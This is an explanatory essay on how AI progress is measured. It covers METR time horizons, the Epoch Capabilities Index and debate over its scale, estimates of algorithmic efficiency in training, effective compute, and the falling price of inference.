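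METR's own research supports the objection. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Since most tasks in the suite are self-contained and automatically scored, a five-hour horizon probably overstates what a model can do with five hours of ordinary office work.

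Even within METR's suite, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the suite's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Equal steps in time horizon therefore need not be equal steps in capability.

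Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. The criticism of the sample matters more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which is possible because METR relies mostly on estimates for the long tasks and on measured times for the rest.

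Data from real work is a harder test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that models' horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's results suggest. Some gap is expected, because METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer, whereas employees rely on years of knowledge about their company's code and plans. But Naam also finds that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A fixed disadvantage from missing context wouldn't explain slower growth. Four months is short, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling times would be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at real research.

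METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving the speed by about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

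Scoring the size of an improvement gives more information than recording a pass or fail, and testers don't need to know in advance how long the whole task would take a person. But the results so far come from a single competition, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### What a person can do with the system

A rival definition of effectiveness measures what a person can achieve with an AI system. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is more effective if they can also do at least one thing faster, or do something impossible with Y. This definition often can't rank two systems, because X may help more with proofs and Y with images.

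Under this definition, a system is more effective if people can direct it. A system that solves very hard problems but often misunderstands its instructions may be less effective than a weaker one that does what its user wants. A developer could make a system more effective by improving how it follows instructions, even if the system solved no new problems on its own. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* requires autonomy, so that improvement would count only if it let the system complete new tasks unaided.

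Joint work also counts differently under the two definitions. If Julia Stadlmann's bound on prime gaps could not have fallen to 186 without Astra's help, the whole result counts towards what people can do with Astra, no matter how much of the proof people wrote. On ASI-Bench, the average system scored 24 points higher when a person explained the method, and those points count too. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its Open Problems benchmark's policy on problems that people and AI solve together.

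People often contribute the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right lemmas (the intermediate statements used to prove a theorem) is often much harder than proving them. A mathematician who chooses questions well might therefore achieve a lot with a model that would achieve little choosing its own.

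To test this definition, researchers could randomly assign people to work with X or Y, give them the same tasks and deadline, and compare the results. The results would depend on the people, because a specialist may get much more from a system than a beginner does, and on what other tools they were allowed to use. In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet let its users sort far more pictures than they could by hand, but it adds nothing for someone who has today's free tools. A comparison across years would therefore have to keep the other available tools the same, and even then people couldn't unlearn a discovery that an earlier system helped to make.

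## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Comparing AI systems released several years apart is difficult because no benchmark stays useful for that long. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In Epoch's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition math problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

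GSM8K is too easy to measure GPT-5, and FrontierMath is too hard to measure GPT-4. Both models have results on OTIS Mock AIME, but GPT-4's score of 1% gives little idea of how far below the test's level it was. Claude 2, a weaker model overall, scored 3%. At such low scores, a lucky answer or two can reverse two models' ranking.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model one score. A single score is a workable summary because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

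### From benchmark scores to capabilities

The method assigns each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, a score of 88% places a model at +2, a score of 50% places it at 0, and a score of 27% places it at −1.

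A benchmark's steepness determines how wide a range of models it can measure. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI is steeper. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

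Suppose the model at +2 also takes a harder benchmark and scores 27%. If the steepness is again 1, the harder benchmark must have a difficulty of 3, because a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%. A newer model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark is then at +4, even if it never took the easier one. A second model that has taken both benchmarks provides a check on the steepness. If that model is at +1 and scores 12% on the harder benchmark, the steepness is indeed 1.

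Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models would have been only weakly connected to the rest. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores and isn't assumed. Leaving out training compute also lets them later compare it with the capabilities to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

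The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every steepness leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the starting point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

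According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI now combines 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian fit instead of the paper's least-squares fit. The Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for every model except the two anchors, whose values Epoch fixes. Each range describes the model's position relative to the anchors. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

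### What the index shows

The table gives the ECI of four leading models. The values for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the value for GPT-6 Astra from Epoch's September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

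The formula converts the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra into expected benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, GPT-5 should score 50%. Astra should score 97% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, but only 80% if it is as shallow as WeirdML.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so the index shows no sign of a large change of pace over the past two years.

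Test conditions affect the index just as they affect a single benchmark. Epoch lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and at 142.5 with it, a difference equal to almost four months of progress at recent rates. The index also doesn't account for speed or price, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so a new model that matched GPT-5's scores at a hundredth of the cost would get 150 too.

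### The acceleration of 2024

To test whether progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models, along with the date at which the lines met. The fitted date was April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units per year (roughly 8 ECI points) before that date to 0.689 (roughly 16 points) after it. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* reports similar rates, 8.2 and 15.5 points per year, from an April 2026 update by Epoch.

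Fitting two lines that can meet at any point will nearly always produce a slight bend, even if the true trend is straight. Ho and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated histories in which they knew whether progress had accelerated. When every model's growth rate doubled and the scores were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two to three months. But in histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed.

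They had decided to count a change as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled. The real slope rose by a factor of 1.95, so the acceleration narrowly failed their test, and with so many false alarms even a pass would have been modest evidence. The later data strengthen the case, because a chance fluctuation probably wouldn't have lasted more than two years. The cause is less clear. Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress with reasoning models, but OpenAI's first, o1-preview, came out five months after the estimated break.

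The average rate of progress is better supported than the break. It was 0.55 units a year from 2023, and when Ho and colleagues refitted the data 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, the median was 0.54. They also checked whether developers had inflated the scores by focusing on the benchmarks they advertise. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on those benchmarks than on others, but the difference could be due to chance.

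### Whether the gaps have a meaning

What the index can show about speed depends on its type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Twenty minutes is twice as long as ten minutes, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because 0°C is not a true zero.

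Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Ratios between scores aren't meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so it would be wrong to call GPT-5 20% more capable than a model that scores 125. The slope of the trend also has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

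Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the index does not have equal intervals. The order of the models may be roughly right, but the sizes of the gaps come from the curve that Epoch assumes. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1. The logistic curve places them at 0, 2 and 3.9, so the second gap is almost as large as the first. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the models would be in the same order, but the second gap would be about a quarter of the first.

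Overlapping benchmarks reduce this freedom, because a harder benchmark would measure the two better models in the middle of its range, where the choice of curve matters less. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis agrees that changing the curve would barely affect the overall trend.

He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the scores no longer determine the gaps. One could replace every capability C with e^C and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but a straight upward trend would become an exponential one. The assumption of a shared curve rules this out, but real benchmarks fit that curve only approximately.

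The gaps don't always match people's impressions either. When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people had found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis thinks there was never any reason to expect a match, because the gaps are largely products of the formula.

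### Benchmarks that change with the models

Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between current models, so they change the tests as the models change. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 involve mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He suspects that the index has shifted towards measuring the strengths of newer models.

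Such a shift could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Suppose each new generation of models gains 10 points in reasoning and 2 points in everything else. If half the tests involve reasoning, the average gain is 6 points. If four fifths of them do, the average gain is 8.4 points, or 40% more, even though the models are improving at the same rate.

Lewis considers his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the formula already accounts for the difference. The shift might even be appropriate, since difficult work may depend more on reasoning than easy work does.

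The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, which seems to confirm the acceleration. But Lewis suspects that the same kind of distortion affects both measures. METR's suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and he finds that the trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. A long task requires many successful steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the chance of completing the task. For example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the completion rate for a ten-step task from 35% to 60%.

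### Straight lines and exponentials

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The two charts give very different impressions of AI progress, but they are close to being the same chart with different vertical axes. METR's curve for a model's chance of completing a task can also take the form

P(t) = σ(b(ln h − ln t))

where t is again the human time for a task and h the 50% horizon. This is the formula behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When ln h rises by the same amount each year, h itself grows exponentially.

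Capability scores also match measured time horizons well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability on their scale. They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models in METR's data and used the rest to check it. The R², a measure of fit whose maximum is 1, was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used only GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 or 15 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

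If the two measures contain much the same information, we can't tell from the data whether capability itself is growing steadily or exponentially. Time is a ratio scale, but a model that can do tasks that take a person two hours isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can only do one-hour tasks. Lewis puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

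Lewis proposes that the time horizon grows exponentially because of how people work. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in the horizon. The time also depends on the person, and METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. Still, an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably treat a doubled horizon as a doubling of something valuable.

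### What can still be said

Some people who responded to Lewis saw little to dispute. One commenter wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with him, and another argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. The best defence of the index is that it can be useful for prediction without true intervals. It predicts METR's horizons better than most single benchmarks do. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62.

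Rankings are reliable only when the gap between two models is large. *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 a score of 149.6 with high reasoning effort and 150.0 with medium effort, even though it did better with high effort on both of the mathematics benchmarks listed. Epoch also refits all the scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. *Interpreting ECI* puts o1 no higher than 140.8, compared with 142.3 in the table above.

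Time lags between developers remain valid too, because they depend only on the order of the models. If one company's model reaches a certain score in March and a rival's first reaches it in September, the rival is six months behind on this measure, however much capability a point represents. Ho and colleagues report that the ten best models at the end of 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

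Forecasting the index is also legitimate, because later scores can prove a forecast wrong. Ho and colleagues found that a trend fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Their 2025 trend, 0.55 units a year on their scale, is about 13 ECI points a year. Extending it from GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 164 for September 2026. This was also a slight underestimate, since Astra scored three points higher.

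It is much harder to tell from such a forecast what a future system will be able to do. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. There is also no official human score for comparison, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty doesn't work for both.

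Claims about the speed of progress need the most care. The ECI rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This means AI capability improved nearly twice as fast only if equal intervals on the index represent equal gains in capability and the changing mix of benchmarks had no effect. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones instead, and comparing samples of the models' work side by side.

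A complete halt would be easier to establish than a slowdown. If new models stopped scoring higher than old ones on benchmarks that still had room for improvement, the trend would be flat on any scale that kept the models in the same order. But a drop in the yearly gain from 15 points to 10 could mean either that progress had slowed or that a point near the top of the scale represents more capability than one lower down.

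## Measuring efficiency in training

Training compute is easier to compare than capability, because a count of arithmetic operations has a true zero. Researchers measure training efficiency by fixing a level of performance, finding the least training compute used to reach it in each of two years, and dividing the earlier figure by the later one. If that level took 10^24 operations in 2022 and 10^23 in 2024, training became ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2 times as efficient each year.

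Published estimates range from under 2 times a year to about 60, partly because researchers disagree about which models should count.

### Image recognition and early language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changed over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that by 2019 developers needed only 1/44 as much. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year on average.

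Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied ImageNet but found faster progress. Tadepalli gives their result as a halving of the required compute every 9 months, or about a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, or about 8-fold to 1.4-fold per year, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, uses the same rate but lets the user adjust it, because progress in computer vision may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

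*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured their performance by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to Tadepalli, the compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues use a halving time of 8 months and put the total efficiency gain over the period at 22,000 times.

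The language-model paper used a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time. This uses more data than comparing models at a single performance level, but newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell which improved their performance. The paper also assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. One of its authors, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now calls that assumption "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

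Other figures seem to support the estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4 times a year, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from a study of AI prices. But the price study concerns the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

### Frontier models and followers

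Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark-stitching method underlies the ECI, tried to separate algorithms from compute more directly. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

where k determines how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The models in a family share their algorithms and data, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute. The average k was 0.168.

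With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A higher b means that less compute is needed to reach the same C, and at this rate the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies an efficiency gain of about 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

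*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year*, written in late 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returns to the simple procedure. The performance levels are scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each level, the researcher selected every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the fall in compute. The table shows six of the thirteen levels.

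| Minimum score | Period | Models on the line | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210 times |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17 times |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2.1 times |
| 65 | September 2025 | 1 | none |

The median gain is 16-fold per year. A weighted average that excludes levels 50 and above is 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

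The weighted average depends heavily on the score of 45 and would fall from 57 to about 25 without it. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach that score, using a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week. The line stays very steep even without Grok 3, but it covers only seven months.

Errors in the compute data can also inflate the result. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each point, so it is especially likely to pick one whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave a result of about 200 times a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

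Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper with Ho, objected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe the developers of both models used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When the MIRI researcher removed the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× a year but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overestimated progress, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, but he agreed that 3× a year was too low.

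Shah and the MIRI researcher differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Shah expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall by a factor of about 13 in the year to September 2026, and the MIRI researcher expected a factor of 20. MIRI's summary of the post gives an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200 for the researcher's estimate.

Part of the gap between 6 and 60 arises because the two figures measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is the rate at which better algorithms would improve the best models, given some assumed growth in compute. Catching up can be faster, because a follower knows the result is possible and may be able to copy the leader's methods or train on the output of the leader's model.

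Differences in method also explain some of the gap. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues used much the same procedure as the MIRI post and found a median improvement of about 10-fold per year, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. They consider these figures less reliable than their main result. The MIRI researcher disagrees, because the main result depends on a k estimated from only twelve models.

### Distillation and data

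Developers can save a lot of compute through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one that already exists. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. By the usual ratio of old compute to new, training became about 33 times as efficient. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer who had neither would have to train both, using 103% of BERT's training compute.

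Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. The MIRI researcher included them because developers will normally be able to use existing models to train new ones, and because companies often don't disclose whether they have done so. Including them makes sense for predicting how soon many developers will be able to afford today's capabilities, but less so for predicting progress at the frontier, because the developer of the best model has no better one to imitate.

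Reasoning models also complicate the comparison, because the MIRI post uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counts only the compute for training. In one of its examples, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens, so it is more expensive to use, which offsets some of the saving in training.

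Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data matters more than better algorithms, and Epoch AI finds the case fairly persuasive. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now filter the text heavily and add synthetic text written by other models. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Even this depended on data, which first made models good enough to earn some of the rewards.

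In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of model recipe and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the improvement in data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes to 3.7 times as much. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so combining improvements measured one at a time can greatly exaggerate the total.

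The large share attributed to data may not hold for the biggest models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful selection because they can't absorb as much text. Filtering can also improve a fixed body of text only to a limited extent. Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice, and another test could favour different data.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

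The best guess in Epoch AI's post is that training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models are not very different in design. Better data could account for part of the gain. Another possible explanation is that a few inventions save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

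Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. They started with the LSTM, a type of neural network common in language processing before the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. At small scale, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Even after they added estimates from other studies for data and a few other improvements, the total was below 100, far short of the 22,000 that the earlier research had found.

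They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two trends, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

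The other change that depended on scale was in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Guidance from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, put too much of a growing budget into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

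The innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale together contributed only a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the gain in this analysis came from a single change of design, whereas Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements.

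The 2023 figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. It is for 1.3 × 10^22 operations, more than 100,000 times as many as any of the LSTM runs, which according to Epoch AI all used less than 10^17. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from the same research, probably from an earlier version, so the exact figure is not settled. The general pattern has other support, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds that some other innovations leave training efficiency unchanged or even reduce it at small scale.

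If gains depend on scale, a single yearly multiplier can be misleading. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold whenever compute grows a thousandfold. If a developer keeps the same transformer design but quadruples its compute every year, the transformer's advantage will grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Efficiency will seem to improve rapidly without any new invention.

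Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers train them with increasing compute, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of 2. A yearly rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which older algorithm is the baseline and how much compute is used.

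The gains also differ between developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give over ten years. A university group with a small budget would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms. The group could also easily overlook an important invention, because the benefit might not show up in small experiments.

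Epoch AI points out, however, that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer trains a model using 10^26 operations and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2024, the training run's effective compute is 10^27 operations, the number needed to get the same result with the 2024 algorithms.

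Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency improves about 3 times. Together they give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 times a year. The first two factors give 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

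The factor of 2.5 reflects higher spending rather than greater efficiency. A company that buys two and a half times as many chips has more compute, but each dollar buys no more than before. Without the growth in spending, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of about 3.4 million, compared with over 30 billion at the full rate of 11.25 times a year. Growth in spending accounts for the difference, a factor of nearly 10,000.

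The factor of 3 is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues support it partly with the ImageNet research, but Hernandez and Brown's result works out at only 1.7 times a year and Erdil and Besiroglu's at 2.5. If the factor were 6, as Ho and colleagues found, effective compute would grow by 22.5 times a year, or 9 times without the extra investment.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each would stay the same if the others changed, which is doubtful if algorithmic gains depend on scale. In the example above, the transformer's advantage grew tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. At that rate, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.55 a year if physical compute grows by 3.75 times a year, but by only 1.14 if investment stops growing and compute grows by 1.5 times a year. Effective compute would therefore probably grow more slowly than 4.5 times a year if companies stopped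 increasing their spending.

### Tasks with no earlier cost

To calculate an efficiency gain, researchers need one model that reached a level and a later one that reached it with less compute. At a score of 65, the MIRI researcher's line has only one model because no later model in the dataset reached that score with less compute, so the table has no yearly gain for that level. A similar problem arises whenever a system does something for the first time. GPT-6 Astra settled two Erdős conjectures that no earlier system had settled, so there is no earlier model's training compute to compare with Astra's. If a later model settles them with less compute, the ratio will measure progress since Astra but not Astra's own advance over earlier systems.

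Researchers can estimate the missing compute figure by extending a trend, but the result depends heavily on the trend they choose. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. If their formula held for GPT-4's algorithms and data, matching GPT-5 with those methods would have taken e^(1.05/k) times GPT-4's training compute. That is about 500 times with k = 0.168, about 190 times with the k from LLaMA 2, and about 6,300 times with the k from LLaMA 3.1. Nobody has trained such a model, and models built with GPT-4's methods might have stopped improving well before that point.

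The method can also miss inventions that make larger training runs possible. Patel and Han argue that research on model design contributed mainly by enabling these runs rather than by saving compute. In a very large run, the calculations that adjust the model can become unstable, or the hardware can run out of memory. If an older recipe fails at that scale, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, so the improvement has no efficiency ratio there. In a small experiment where both recipes work, the new one may appear to save almost no compute.

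## Measuring efficiency in use: the price of a fixed result

A developer trains a model once, but every task the model does afterwards costs money. To track that cost, researchers again fix a level of performance, but they compare the lowest price of reaching it at different dates. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from about 5-fold to 50-fold, even though developers' prices are public, which should make them easier to track than training compute. The data in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) don't show whether the price of a task is falling at all. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit.

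### Tokens, tasks, compute and energy

The price per token is the easiest figure to find, but models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 20 cents. A year later, a new model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at greater length and uses 100,000 tokens. The task now costs 10 cents, only half as much as before, even though the token price has fallen tenfold.

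Failed attempts add to the cost. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability q, the average cost per success is a/q, as long as the user can tell when an attempt has succeeded. If the older model in the example succeeds 90% of the time and the newer one 45% of the time, a completed task costs about 22 cents with either model.

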